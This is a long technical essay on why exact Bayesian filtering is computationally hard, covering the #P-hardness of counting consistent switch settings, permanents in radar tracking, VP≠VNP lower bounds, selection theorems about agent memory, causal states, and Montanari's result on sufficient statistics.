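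Cooper's *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Inference Using Bayesian Belief Networks* (1990) proves that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. The proof turns a 3-SAT formula into a network. Each variable in the formula becomes a node that is true or false with equal probability, each clause becomes a node that is true when the clause holds, and a final node is true when every clause holds. The final node has a positive probability of being true exactly when the formula has a solution, so a fast algorithm for exact inference would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

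If an agent's model is right, at least one state fits all its observations, because the actual state of the world produced them. The agent therefore never has to work out whether such a state exists. Computing the posterior probabilities is still hard, because they depend on how many states fit.

Imagine n switches that never move, each independently on or off with probability 1/2. Each reading shows whether at least one of two particular switches is on. Suppose every reading so far has been "yes". The setting with every switch on fits any such history, so finding one consistent setting is trivial. All consistent settings are equally probable, so the posterior probability of "all on" is 1 divided by their number. For example, with three switches and readings about the first two and the last two, five settings are consistent and the probability of "all on" is 1/5. An agent that could look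 up this one entry of its belief state would therefore know how many settings are consistent.

The count in turn gives the answer to an NP-hard problem. Each switch can be drawn as a point, with a line joining two points if a reading has compared them. A setting is consistent if no two switches that are off are joined. The NP-hard problem is to find the largest set of points with no two joined, which Vlassis and colleagues used in their proof about blind controllers.

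We can get the size of that set from a count by replacing each switch with n + 1 copies and, wherever a reading compared two of the original switches, comparing every copy of one with every copy of the other. A set of k unjoined points in the original drawing then corresponds to (2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1)ᵏ consistent settings, because any nonempty group of copies of each of its switches can be off. The original drawing has at most 2ⁿ unjoined sets, so all the sets of size k or smaller together contribute fewer settings than a single set of size k + 1. The total number of consistent settings therefore determines the largest k.

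Valiant proved in 1979 that counting the consistent settings is #P-complete, and Roth proved the same of exact inference in Bayesian networks in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* (1996). Toda proved that every problem in the polynomial hierarchy reduces to #P, as Fortnow mentions on the Computational Complexity blog. A fast exact filter for factored models would therefore solve all of those problems quickly.

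An agent that only had to give the probability of one switch at a time would face the same difficulty. The probability of "all on" is the probability that the first switch is on, times the probability that the second is on given that the first is, and so on. Once a switch is known to be on, the "yes" readings that involve it have no effect, so each factor is a one-switch probability in a smaller problem of the same kind. Answering n such questions therefore gives the probability of "all on", and from that the count.

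### Where the cost falls

In the switch example, two hundred readings about a hundred switches take up fewer than 400 bytes, and recording another one is trivial. This record determines the posterior, so an agent that stores it has the posterior implicitly. The hard part is calculating exact probabilities from the record. The agent could do this with little memory by trying every setting of the switches in turn and keeping a running total, but it would have to go through 2¹⁰⁰ settings.

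Using an explicit posterior only changes where this computation happens. Suppose some agent state allowed both fast updates and fast exact answers. The agent could then process any history one reading at a time and compute the count quickly. So no agent state allows both unless every function in #P can be computed in polynomial time.

Preparation doesn't remove the difficulty in general. For a given number of switches, the environment is always the same and only the readings vary, so a designer could study it for years before the agent started. If a polynomial amount of prepared information were always enough for fast exact answers, every NP problem would have polynomial-size circuits. Karp and Lipton proved in 1980 that the polynomial hierarchy would then collapse to its second level.

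Most histories in this environment are easy, though. If the sensor picks its pairs at random, about a quarter of its readings will usually be "no", and each of those shows that two switches are off. A "yes" for a pair that includes one of those switches then shows that the other is on. With a hundred switches, several hundred readings are normally enough to identify the state of every one. A run of two hundred "yes" readings has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring. By contrast, cryptographers believe that even typical histories are hard with noisy parity checks, in which an unreliable sensor reports whether an odd number of chosen bits are 1.

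### Tasks that need the number and tasks that don't

Whether an agent needs to compute exact probabilities depends on what it is rewarded for. Suppose it is rewarded for naming any setting of the switches that fits all the readings. It can mark as off only the switches that a "no" has shown to be off, and mark the rest as on. This setting always fits the readings, and the agent never needs a probability to find it. The task is easy even though computing the posterior is hard, so an agent that computed the posterior would be wasting its effort.

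Suppose a bookmaker offers the agent a ticket that pays 1 if the seventh switch is on, at a price that varies from one offer to the next. The agent does best to buy when the posterior probability exceeds the price. Each correct choice therefore shows whether the probability is above the price, so anyone with a program that always chose correctly could find the exact probability by binary search, using about 2n prices. This makes optimal betting as hard as exact inference, whatever state the agent keeps.

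But a bettor whose estimate is off by 0.01 makes a mistake only when the price is within 0.01 of the true probability, and then loses at most 0.01 on average. Only a bettor who must never make a mistake needs the exact number. In practice, it matters whether a good estimate takes much less computation, and that varies from one family of models to another.

### Models with a simple enough structure

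Some factored models allow fast exact inference. If thirty switches are in a row and the agent has a "yes" for each pair of neighbors, an algorithm can count the consistent settings by moving along the row with two running totals, one for settings in which the latest switch is on and one for those in which it is off. A switch can be on whatever the previous one was, but it can be off only if the previous one was on. So at each step the new "on" total is the sum of the two old totals, and the new "off" total is the old "on" total. After 29 steps, the two totals add up to 2,178,309 consistent settings out of about a billion. The last switch is on in 1,346,269 of them, so the probability that it is on is about 0.62.

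This works because the rest of the row depends on the earlier switches only through the latest one. Treewidth measures how far a network is from being this simple. To find it, we arrange the variables in overlapping groups and link the groups into a tree. Any two variables that appear in the same probability table must share a group, and the groups containing any one variable must be connected. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest group in the arrangement that keeps that group smallest. A row has a treewidth of 1, and a k × k grid has a treewidth of k. For on-off variables, exact inference takes time roughly proportional to the number of variables, but that time doubles each time the treewidth rises by 1.

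This is harder to exploit over many time steps. The row of thirty pumps is simple at any one moment, but over time it becomes a grid thirty pumps wide and as long as the history. If the history is only five steps long, an algorithm can work along the row instead of forward in time, using tables of a few thousand entries. When the history is thirty steps long, both directions require very large tables. An agent with a short history may therefore do better to keep its raw readings and calculate answers when it needs them than to carry an explicit belief state with a billion entries.

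Actions sometimes leave most of a belief state unchanged. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy call a variable passive under an action if it can change only when certain variables that directly affect it change. Their example is a robot arm with three joints, each at one of 360 angles, which makes about 47 million states. Turning the third joint cannot move the first two. Suppose a filter keeps one table for the first and second joints and another for the second and third, with 259,200 entries in total. It can then leave the first table unchanged when it predicts the effect of the turn. The method is exact under certain assumptions and approximate otherwise, and it ran on artificial processes with up to a trillion states.

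*The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, 2010) gives the best-known argument that low treewidth is also necessary for fast inference. It proves that, if the exponential-time hypothesis is true, no polynomial-time algorithm can do exact inference on arbitrary networks of unbounded treewidth. That hypothesis has been refuted, so the theorem no longer gives any reason to believe its conclusion.

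An earlier paper, *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models* (2008) by Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha, holds up better. It reached a similar conclusion by assuming that NP problems don't all have polynomial-size circuits and that a conjecture about finding grids inside graphs of high treewidth is true. Chekuri and Chuzhoy have since proved a weaker form of the conjecture, which is enough for this result. So there is still a good case that low treewidth is close to necessary if an algorithm has to handle whatever probabilities appear in the tables.

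Particular probabilities can make exact inference easy even in a tangled network. For example, suppose a reliable sensor reports whether an odd number of bits in a chosen group are 1. Each reading is then a linear equation, and an agent can solve hundreds of them by Gaussian elimination, however the groups overlap.

The refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis also bears directly on filtering, because the new algorithm counts solutions. For formulas with n variables and clauses of a fixed length, Computational Complexity gives a running time dominated by 2 raised to a constant multiple of n log log n / √(log n). In principle this speeds up exact inference from observations like those in the three-bit example, but there may be no gain in practice. If the constant were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the algorithm would be no faster than trying every setting when there are a hundred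 variables, and it would start to help only above about 65,000 variables.

### Matching measurements to targets

Engineers face this sort of counting problem when they track several objects at once. A radar blip doesn't show which aircraft produced it. In the simplest case, each of n aircraft produces exactly one blip, there are no false alarms, and the tracker has to weigh every way of matching blips to aircraft.

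Suppose there are two aircraft and blips appear at two places. The table below gives the probability that each aircraft would produce a blip at each place.

| | Blip 1 | Blip 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft A | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Aircraft B | 0.3 | 0.5 |

If A produced blip 1 and B produced blip 2, the probability of the data is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. If A produced blip 2 and B produced blip 1, it is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The two matchings were equally likely beforehand, so the posterior probability of the first is 0.30 / 0.36, or about 0.83. An agent that considered A by itself would put the probability that A produced blip 1 at only 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75, because it would miss the evidence that B is the better match for blip 2.

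The normalizing constant, 0.36, is the permanent of the table. Each way of choosing one entry from every row, with no two in the same column, gives a product, and the permanent is the sum of these products. The determinant subtracts half of the products instead of adding them, so here it is 0.30 − 0.06 = 0.24. Gaussian elimination computes determinants in polynomial time, but Valiant proved that computing the permanent exactly is #P-complete even when every entry is 0 or 1.

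Twenty aircraft have 20! matchings, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. A formula that Ryser published in 1963 avoids going through them one by one by using sums over sets of columns. In the example, it takes the product of the two row totals, 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and subtracts the product down each column, 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, leaving 0.36. For n aircraft, the formula takes about n × 2ⁿ operations. Twenty aircraft need about 21 million, which a computer can do in a small fraction of a second. Sixty aircraft would take a computer doing a trillion operations per second about two years.

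The problem is also often easier when the aircraft are far apart. If the twenty aircraft fly in five groups of four, so far apart that each blip could belong to only one group, the permanent is the product of five smaller permanents, each a sum over 24 matchings. The problem is hard when the aircraft are crowded together and almost any blip could belong to almost any of them.

An explicit posterior with one entry for each possible sequence of matchings also grows over time, by a factor of n! with every radar scan. Even with two aircraft, it has more than a million entries after twenty scans, although the record of blips contains only forty positions.

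### What VP ≠ VNP implies for exact filters

Until November 2026, the argument that no exact tracker can be fast depended on unproved assumptions such as P ≠ NP. The proof of VP ≠ VNP removes the need for those assumptions, but only for programs that use arithmetic operations alone.

An arithmetic circuit starts with the entries of a table and some constants, then adds and multiplies them, and it can reuse intermediate results. VP contains the families of polynomials that have circuits of polynomial size, with limits on the number of variables and the degree. VNP contains families that are sums of exponentially many values of such polynomials. The permanent is as hard as anything in VNP. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (2026) explains that proving the permanent needs circuits larger than any polynomial is equivalent to proving VP ≠ VNP, except in number systems where 1 + 1 = 0.

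Anthropic's proof gives a lower bound of 2 to the power (log n)^(4/3), with an unspecified constant in the exponent, for an n × n table. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day, with a slightly weaker exponent of 5/4 instead of 4/3 (Aaronson, 2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*). Zhou has since derived VP ≠ VNP over every field from a general theory of tensors, which are arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions (2026, *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors*).

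For trackers, this directly implies that no polynomial-size circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the exact normalizing constant from the n² probabilities. By two standard arguments, allowing divisions or comparisons doesn't help. Strassen showed in 1973 how to remove divisions from such a circuit with only a polynomial increase in size. A program with comparisons, such as "if this number is larger than that one", follows one fixed sequence of operations throughout some small region of possible tables, and a sequence that computes the permanent correctly throughout a region computes it everywhere.

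The bound also covers a tracker that never outputs the normalizing constant and reports only the probability that a given aircraft produced a given blip. That probability is the table's entry for the pair times the permanent of the table without that row and column, divided by the permanent of the full table. In the two-aircraft example, the tracker reports 5/6 for A and blip 1. Dividing 0.6 by 5/6 gives 0.72, and multiplying by the remaining entry, 0.5, gives the permanent, 0.36. For a larger table, n such steps recover the permanent, so computing exact pairing probabilities also requires more than polynomially many arithmetic operations.

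The theorem is of little use for a specific number of aircraft. If the unspecified constant were 1 and the logarithm were to base 2, the bound for twenty aircraft would be about 130 operations, fewer than the 400 entries in the table. It would exceed n³ only above 134 million aircraft. Aaronson gives the best known upper bound as roughly 2ⁿ, which leaves a very large gap between the upper and lower bounds. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* describes an exponential lower bound as a long-term goal.

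The theorem also doesn't cover programs that work on the digits of numbers, as programs on ordinary computers can. On the Computational Complexity blog, Fortnow warns that arithmetic circuits could be much weaker than ordinary ones. For example, a randomized algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether an arithmetic circuit in VP computes anything other than zero, while the corresponding question is NP-complete even for very shallow logical circuits. So no one has proved that a polynomial-time exact tracker on an ordinary computer is impossible, though such a tracker would make every function in #P computable in polynomial time.

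### Estimating the permanent instead

Approximate tracking is easier. In *A Polynomial-Time Approximation Algorithm for the Permanent of a Matrix with Nonnegative Entries* (2004), Jerrum, Sinclair and Vigoda gave a randomized algorithm that estimates the permanent to within any chosen percentage, with high probability, in time polynomial in n and in the accuracy required. Probabilities are never negative, so the algorithm applies to every table a tracker could encounter, including the crowded ones.

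The algorithm takes a random walk among matchings, making a small change at each step and sometimes leaving one aircraft and one blip unpaired for a while. Complete matchings could be so rare that the walk would hardly ever reach them, so the algorithm weights the incomplete ones to keep the two in balance. To find those weights, it starts from a table in which all pairings are equally plausible and gradually changes the entries to the real ones, adjusting the weights along the way. After polynomially many steps, the complete matchings that the walk visits are close to random draws from the posterior. The fraction of them that pair aircraft A with blip 1 estimates the probability that A produced that blip.

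The guarantee is more useful for large n than for small n. Bezáková, Štefankovič, Vazirani and Vigoda later reduced the running time to about n⁷ for tables of zeros and ones. For twenty aircraft this is over a billion steps, so Ryser's exact formula is faster. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the estimate becomes faster at around thirty aircraft.

In the worst case, no such shortcut exists for the switches. With a few more copies of each switch, even a count that was wrong by a factor of ten would determine the largest unjoined set, so estimating the count is NP-hard. Exact answers are #P-hard for both the switches and the aircraft, but good estimates are feasible only for the aircraft. A tracker that samples matchings doesn't compute the posterior exactly, but its samples still represent the posterior, and drawing more of them makes that representation more accurate.

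## Proofs about what a successful agent must remember

A tracker that samples matchings keeps an approximate posterior because engineers designed it to. Selection theorems are attempts to derive such structure from good performance alone. Evolution and training both favor agents that perform well, so a selection theorem describes the kind of agent they are likely to produce.

An agent with the same agent state after two different histories must behave the same way after both. If the histories require different actions, it does badly after at least one of them. An agent that rarely does badly must therefore have different agent states after most such histories.

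### Bets on future observations

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, makes this argument quantitative by having the agent bet. Each bet specifies a sequence of actions and an event, such as an alarm on at least two of the next three readings. The agent bets on whether the event will happen, takes the actions, and wins if it was right.

Suppose the event has probability p given the history, and let the margin m be the distance between p and 1/2. The better bet wins with probability 1/2 + m, and the worse bet with probability 1/2 − m. Nayebi defines regret as the fraction of the best possible win rate that the agent gives up. An agent that always makes the worse bet has a regret of 4m/(1 + 2m), and one that makes it with probability w has w times that regret. Mistakes near even odds therefore add little regret. Always making the worse bet gives a regret of 0.04 if p is 0.51,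 and 0.67 if p is 0.75.

The agent's memory can be any function of its history, as long as its bets depend on the history only through that memory. Nayebi then considers random pairs of histories that end with the same observation, so that the latest reading can't tell them apart, together with a random bet. Sometimes the agent has the same memory after both histories, although the event has probability at least 1/2 + γ after one and at most 1/2 − γ after the other. The probability of drawing such a case is the aliased mass, q. Nayebi's Theorem 5 is

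average regret ≥ q × c(γ) / 2, where c(γ) = 4γ / (1 + 2γ)

This is because, in each of these cases, the agent has the same memory after both histories and so bets for the event with the same probability. Betting for it is wrong after one history and betting against it is wrong after the other, so the agent's error probabilities add up to 1 and average 1/2. Each margin is at least γ, so an agent certain to err would have regret of at least c(γ) after either history. The average regret over the two histories is therefore at least c(γ)/2, and these cases occur with probability q.

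With γ = 0.25, c(γ) is 1/1.5, or 2/3. If the aliased mass is 0.1, the average regret is at least 0.1 × (2/3) / 2, or about 0.033. Conversely, if we measured an agent's average regret at 0.01, we could conclude that its aliased mass was at most 0.03.

The penalty can be small even when the memory is crude. The valve agent that believes the latest reading treats three alarms in a row the same as two silences followed by an alarm, although the probability that the next reading is an alarm is 0.72 after the first history and 0.47 after the second. The agent bets on an alarm both times. This is a mistake after the second history, but it still wins 47% of the time, compared with 53% for betting on silence.

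### Which distinctions the bets require

An agent can have low regret on these bets without knowing any probabilities. Nayebi's Proposition 1 gives an example with four hidden states. The first observation is uninformative, and after it the agent sees either 0 forever or 1 forever. In one version, the run of 0s has probability 0.6, and in another it has probability 0.9. The best bet on any event is "for" if an endless run of 0s would make the event happen, and "against" otherwise. The best bets are the same in both versions, so a perfect bettor's answers to every possible bet would not reveal which version it was in. An agent could bet perfectly while remembering only that 0 is more likely.

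Bets at many odds do reveal the probability. Nayebi lets the agent choose between a bet that wins if the event happens and a lottery with a known chance of winning. Suppose ten lotteries have chances of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. An ideal agent prefers the bet to six of them if the event's probability is 0.6, and to nine of them if it is 0.9. The fraction of lotteries the agent turns down therefore estimates the probability. With K lotteries, the mean squared error of this estimate is at most twice the average regret plus 1/(4K²). For ten lotteries and an average regret of 0.01, the typical error is at most 0.15.

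Whether an agent needs numerical probabilities to perform well depends on how many different odds its tasks involve. An operator who should shut down the plant whenever the probability that the valve is stuck exceeds 0.2 only needs to know whether the probability is above that threshold. If the cost of shutting down changes from day to day, the threshold changes too, and the operator needs something much closer to the probability itself.

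The tasks must also come up often enough. If a group of bets makes up a share s of all bets, Nayebi's bound on the aliased mass within that group is 2 × (average regret) / (s × c(γ)). Again with γ = 0.25, an agent with an average regret of 0.001 could still have an aliased mass of 0.3 on bets that make up 1% of the total.

Theorem 5 can understate what an agent must remember, because updating memory can require distinctions that the bets themselves don't. Suppose the valve agent only bets at even odds on the next reading. The right answer is always a single bit, but an agent that stored only that bit would soon bet wrongly. After either one silence or two, it should bet against an alarm. If an alarm then sounds, the probability of another is 0.54 if it followed one silence and 0.47 if it followed two, so the right bets now differ. The theorem doesn't account for this because it allows the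 memory to be any function of the whole history, including one that the agent could not compute from its previous memory and the new reading.

Nayebi also gives conditions under which two successful agents must have equivalent memories. For each history, a bet is labeled "for" if the event's probability is at least 1/2 + γ, "against" if it is at most 1/2 − γ, and "unclear" otherwise. Corollary 5 shows that if two agents' regret approaches zero and their memories make no distinctions beyond these labels, each memory can be translated into the other without loss.

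Much of this conclusion depends on assuming that neither agent remembers anything extra, which low regret does not imply. Nayebi also assumes that whenever two histories have different labels, some bet is clearly "for" after one and clearly "against" after the other. That excludes environments where a bet is clear after one history and unclear after another, and no other bet separates them. Even when the assumptions hold, the two agents share only a list of labels, and many different posteriors can produce the same list.

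### Knowing how the world works without tracking it

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that an outsider can estimate the environment's transition probabilities from the choices of a sufficiently capable agent, even if the agent's observations are completely uninformative. Richens and colleagues proved a similar theorem in 2025 for deterministic agents that can see the state.

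The proof uses goals that work like bets. The agent has to take a certain action in a certain state n times, and its first move commits it to a bet on whether more than k of these attempts will lead to a particular next state. Suppose each attempt has a 0.3 chance of leading there, and n is 100. A good agent will choose "more than k" when k is well below 30 and "at most k" when k is well above 30, so the point where it switches gives an estimate of the probability. If the agent always achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate, Cifuentes's bound puts the estimate within about 0.07 of the true value.

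These goals refer to hidden states, so the agent may achieve one without realizing it. It also doesn't need to navigate. After the first move, it can act at random until it happens to have taken the right action in the right state n times, which is optimal because there is no penalty for delay. The agent has to know the transition probability, but it never needs a belief about which state it is in. The theorem is therefore evidence that capable agents know the model, which the usual POMDP framework takes for granted, but not that they use it to track a posterior.

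Cifuentes points out that the result can fail if the goals refer to observations instead. When every state looks the same, the best policy for such goals doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody could recover them from the agent's choices. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false.

### The raw history satisfies the theorems

An agent that stores its entire history never has the same memory after two different histories. Its aliased mass is therefore zero, and so is Theorem 5's lower bound on its regret. Nayebi's results thus give no reason to prefer storing a posterior to storing the full history.

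The proofs don't account for computing time either. In the environment with a hundred switches, a record of the readings distinguishes every case that a bet could require the agent to distinguish, however long the agent takes to compute its answers. If an agent answered bets well at every price, we could read approximate probabilities off its answers, but its posterior might be only implicit, with each probability calculated from the record when the bet arrived.

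To get from these theorems to a compressed memory, we must also assume that storage is limited or penalized. The agent then has a reason to merge every pair of histories that it can merge and still succeed. The memory it should end up with depends on what it has to predict.

### The smallest memory for perfect prediction

The most demanding case is an agent that must predict everything about its future observations. *Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 2001) groups two histories into the same "causal state" if every possible sequence of future observations has the same probability after both. Shalizi credits this construction to a 1989 paper by Crutchfield and Young in his notes, *Prediction Processes; Markovian (and Conceivably Causal) Representations of Stochastic Processes*.

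Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that the current causal state predicts the future as well as the whole past does, and that no smaller memory can. Here the size of a memory is its entropy, roughly the average number of bits needed to record its contents. A memory that merged histories from two causal states would have to blend their different forecasts, and the blend is less informative on average than knowing which forecast applies. A memory that predicts as well as the whole past can therefore split causal states but can't mix them, and splitting them makes the memory larger. Any such memory of the smallest size is the same as the causal states up to relabeling, except on histories with zero probability.

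In the valve example, if the valve is now stuck with probability b, the next reading is an alarm with probability 0.26 + 0.48b. Different beliefs give different forecasts, so each belief state is its own causal state. An agent that had to predict perfectly with as little memory as possible would have to store the belief state or a relabeled version of it. This is the strongest argument for representing posteriors that the theorems about memory provide, and it requires both perfect prediction and minimal memory.

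The smallest memory can also be coarser than the posterior. Suppose a valve jams half open and may later slip shut, with the same alarm rate and the same chance of coming free in both positions. The probability that the valve is half open depends on how long it has probably been stuck, but the position makes no difference to future alarms, so causal states don't include it. Shalizi and Crutchfield also point out that causal states can be finer than necessary for an agent that only has to predict a limited number of steps. An agent that predicts only the next ten readings can merge two histories whose forecasts differ only after that.

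Minimal memory doesn't guarantee an explicit posterior, because an agent could relabel each belief with its own arbitrary code number and use no more memory.

### Two hidden states and infinitely many beliefs

Limited memory has so far been a reason to store the belief state instead of the history, but it can also be a reason not to store the exact belief state. Each further alarm in an unbroken run raises the probability that the valve is stuck, which approaches about 0.96 but never reaches it. Each of these beliefs gives a different forecast, so perfect prediction requires infinitely many causal states, even though the valve has only two states. Sequences that mix alarms and silences produce beliefs arbitrarily close to every probability between about 0.04 and 0.96.

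In *Divergent Predictive States*, Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021) explain that HMMs with finitely many hidden states generally have infinitely many reachable beliefs, a fact they trace to Blackwell's work in the 1950s. In one of their examples, which has two hidden states and two possible observations, the reachable beliefs form a Cantor set. The best-known Cantor set is what remains of a line segment after removing its middle third, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on forever. Cantor sets have uncountably many points, and the average memory needed to predict the example process perfectly is infinite.

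The main exceptions are HMMs in which the present state and the next observation always determine the next state. Once an agent learned the state of such a process, it would know the state from then on and would need only one memory state per hidden state.

When infinitely many beliefs are reachable, an agent with limited memory has to merge some of them. How much it loses depends on how different the merged beliefs are and how often they occur.

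In some cases the loss is negligible. *Nearly Maximally Predictive Features and Their Dimensions* (Marzen and Crutchfield, 2017) studies a process with two hidden states, A and B. From A, the process always emits a 0, and half the time it moves to B. From B, it either stays and emits a 0 or returns to A and emits a 1, each with probability 1/2. A 1 therefore means that the process has just returned to A. If n zeros follow, the probability that it is in B is n/(n + 1), so the causal state is the number of zeros since the last 1.

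This number has no upper limit, but an agent could stop counting at 20. Only about one in 50,000 of the 1s is followed by a run that long. By then, the probability that the next symbol is a 1 has reached 0.476, and it can never exceed 0.5. An agent with twenty-one memory states, for counts from 0 to 20, can therefore predict almost as well as one with infinitely many. An agent that stored this count would also have the posterior in a very usable form, even though it stored no probabilities.

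### Rounding the belief state

A more general method is to divide the space of beliefs into small boxes and remember only which box the current belief is in. For the valve, boxes of width 0.1 require ten memory states, and forecasts of the next reading from two beliefs in the same box differ by at most 0.048. With a hundred boxes, the maximum difference falls to 0.0048. Such an agent still has an explicit approximation to the posterior, though not the exact posterior.

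Marzen and Crutchfield worked out how the number of boxes grows as the agent's predictions improve. They measure the loss, d, as the information about the future that the whole history contains but the memory does not. When the reachable beliefs are uncountable, the number of boxes grows no faster than about (1/d)^D, where D is the box-counting dimension of the set of reachable beliefs. This dimension measures how quickly the number of occupied boxes increases as the boxes shrink. It is 1 for a line and 2 for a filled triangle, and it can be a fraction for sets with many gaps.

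Their Mess3 example has three hidden states and three symbols. Each state emits its own symbol with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.2. When the process moves to each of the other states with probability 0.05 per step, they estimate D at about 1.9, so the reachable beliefs nearly fill a triangle. Reducing the loss tenfold then takes up to about 80 times as many boxes, or just over six more bits of memory. In another example D is about 0.3, and the same reduction would only double the number of boxes.

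The familiar alternative is to remember the last few observations, which can require far more memory when old observations remain informative for a long time. Suppose there are three possible observations, and remembering one more always removes 10% of the remaining loss. A tenfold reduction in loss then requires remembering 22 more observations, which multiplies the number of possible memories by 3²², or about 31 billion. If observations lose their value quickly, a short record can be as good as a grid of beliefs or better. Marzen and Crutchfield's bound on the memory needed uses whichever method needs less memory.

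These bounds don't include all the error that a small memory can cause. Marzen and Crutchfield assign each history to a box using its exact belief. An agent that remembers only the box has to start its next update from there, so rounding errors can accumulate unless they shrink over later updates. The results are also upper bounds, so a memory that doesn't resemble a rounded posterior might do better with the same number of states.

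Learning from limited data can also favor a small number of memory states. Marzen and Crutchfield generated sequences from the process with states A and B, then used a Bayesian method to infer how many causal states the data supported. The average number grew only logarithmically with sequence length. But this limit applies to a learner that represents each causal state separately. A learner that inferred the two hidden states and their probabilities could run the Bayesian filter and track as many different beliefs as its memory allowed.

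When memory is scarce, an agent also has to choose which distinctions to keep. An earlier paper by Marzen and Crutchfield, *Circumventing the Curse of Dimensionality in Prediction* (2014), examined this choice for a simple chaotic system with four causal states. As they allowed more memory, the best summary added the causal states one at a time, starting with the one most useful for prediction. That ranking treats all information about the future as equally valuable. An agent with a particular task would rank the distinctions differently. For example, the plant operator needs small boxes around 0.2, where the decision changes, but could use much larger ones near 0.9.

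## Proofs that a smaller memory can require more computation

Finding the smallest summary of an agent's history that its task allows, or computing answers from that summary, can take far more computation than keeping a longer one. An agent short only of memory should still use the smallest summary, but an agent also short of computing time has to choose between using more memory and doing more computation.

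### Estimating from averages

Montanari (2014) proved in *Computational Implications of Reducing Data to Sufficient Statistics* that reducing data to a sufficient statistic can make an easy estimation problem intractable. Statisticians usually regard this reduction as a harmless first step.

The model has p on-off variables, which we can picture as p shops that are each open or closed on a given day. Every shop has k competitors. The probability of a day's pattern is proportional to the product of a constant c for each pair of competitors of which exactly one is open and a weight wᵢ for each open shop i. With c above 1, competitors tend to do the opposite of each other. The days are independent. An analyst knows c and which shops compete, and wants to estimate the weights.

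The probability of a whole record of days includes each weight once for every day its shop was open. The record therefore gives information about the weights only through how often each shop opened. These p opening rates are a sufficient statistic for the weights, however long the record is.

The classical argument that the analyst loses nothing by keeping only the rates starts by supposing that some method estimates the weights well from the full record. An analyst who has only the rates can invent a record by drawing one at random from all the records with those rates. This doesn't require knowing the weights, because the correct probabilities for the draw don't depend on them. The invented record has the same distribution as the real one, so the method works equally well on it.

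This argument doesn't count the time it takes to draw the record. Montanari points out that for some models no algorithm can draw it in polynomial time, even approximately, unless RP = NP. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a randomized algorithm can solve in polynomial time with no false "yes" answers and a limited chance of missing a true one. The assumption that RP ≠ NP is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, and nearly as many theorists believe it.

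For some models, Montanari's theorem rules out any fast way of estimating the weights from the rates, including ways that don't involve inventing a record. The proof turns any fast estimator into a fast way of approximating the model's normalizing constant, which is the sum of the products over all 2ᵖ patterns, with every weight set to 1. The logarithm of this constant is the height of the top of a dome-shaped function of the opening rates. At any set of rates, the slopes of the dome are minus the logarithms of the weights that would produce those rates. A good estimator supplies these weights, so an algorithm can use it to follow the slopes to the top. To find the height there, the algorithm starts where nearly every shop is closed and the height is known almost exactly, then adds up the slopes along a path to the top.

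Sly and Sun proved in 2012 that this constant is hard to approximate when every shop has k competitors, k is at least 3, and c is greater than k/(k − 2), which is 3 when k = 3. Unless RP = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate it even to within a factor that grows exponentially with the number of shops, if the growth rate is small enough. Under the same conditions, no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the weights from the opening rates. A longer record doesn't help, because the theorem applies even when the analyst knows the true rates exactly. Montanari adds that traditional fitting methods, which adjust the weights step by step to make the data more probable, have the same problem because they use only the rates.

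With the full record, the task is easy. To estimate a shop's weight, the analyst looks only at the days when all the shop's competitors were closed. If c is 4 and there are three competitors, the odds that the shop is open on such a day are 4³ = 64 times its weight. A shop that opened on 800 of 1,000 such days has odds of 4 to 1, so its estimated weight is 4/64 = 1/16. If the weights stay within fixed limits, the number of days needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of shops.

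This method doesn't need the whole record either. For each shop, the analyst can keep running counts of how often it opened and how often it stayed closed on days when all its competitors were closed. Together with the opening rate, that makes three numbers per shop instead of one. These numbers are still a sufficient statistic, though not the smallest one, and the analyst can estimate the weights from them in polynomial time. Tripling the memory therefore makes the estimation tractable in this example.

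Montanari's theorem is about estimating a model's fixed weights rather than tracking a hidden state, as filtering does, and it doesn't cover posterior probabilities. It does show that a small, easily updated summary can contain all the data's information about the weights, while computing an estimate of the weights from that summary is still intractable.

Reducing data can also save computation. In *Group Invariance and Computational Sufficiency*, Vu (2018) calls a summary computationally sufficient for a set of procedures if it determines the output of each one. One of Vu's examples is the Graphical Lasso, which uses a table of how strongly each pair of variables varies together to find which variables are directly related. Ignoring the weak entries often splits the variables into groups that the method can handle separately. The time per iteration grows with the cube of the number of variables,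 so two groups of fifty take a quarter as long as one group of a hundred. Vu's definition, like the ordinary definition of sufficiency, doesn't limit how long it takes to compute the output from the summary.

### Recognizing that nothing has changed

A similar conflict can arise in filtering. The following example illustrates it using only standard facts about logical formulas, but it is not a published theorem.

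Suppose n hidden bits never change, and every setting is equally likely at the start. At each step, a sensor randomly picks a clause of at most four terms and reports whether it is true. As in the three-bit example, the posterior gives equal probability to every setting that fits the reports, so the belief state amounts to the set of settings still possible. For any two different sets, some sequence of future reports is possible under one and impossible under the other. The sets are therefore also the causal states, and the smallest memory that allows perfect prediction has exactly one state for each set.

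Such an agent has to recognize when a new report changes nothing. Take any formula G made of three-term clauses, and add a new bit y as a fourth term to each clause. In one history, the sensor reports that all these longer clauses are true. In another, it makes the same reports and then also reports that y is true. Both histories are possible, because setting y to true satisfies every longer clause.

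If G has a solution, the first history leaves at least one setting in which y is false, and the extra report in the second history rules out any such setting. If G has no solution, the first history already implies that y is true, so the extra report changes nothing. The agent with the smallest memory therefore ends up in the same memory state after both histories exactly when G has no solution.

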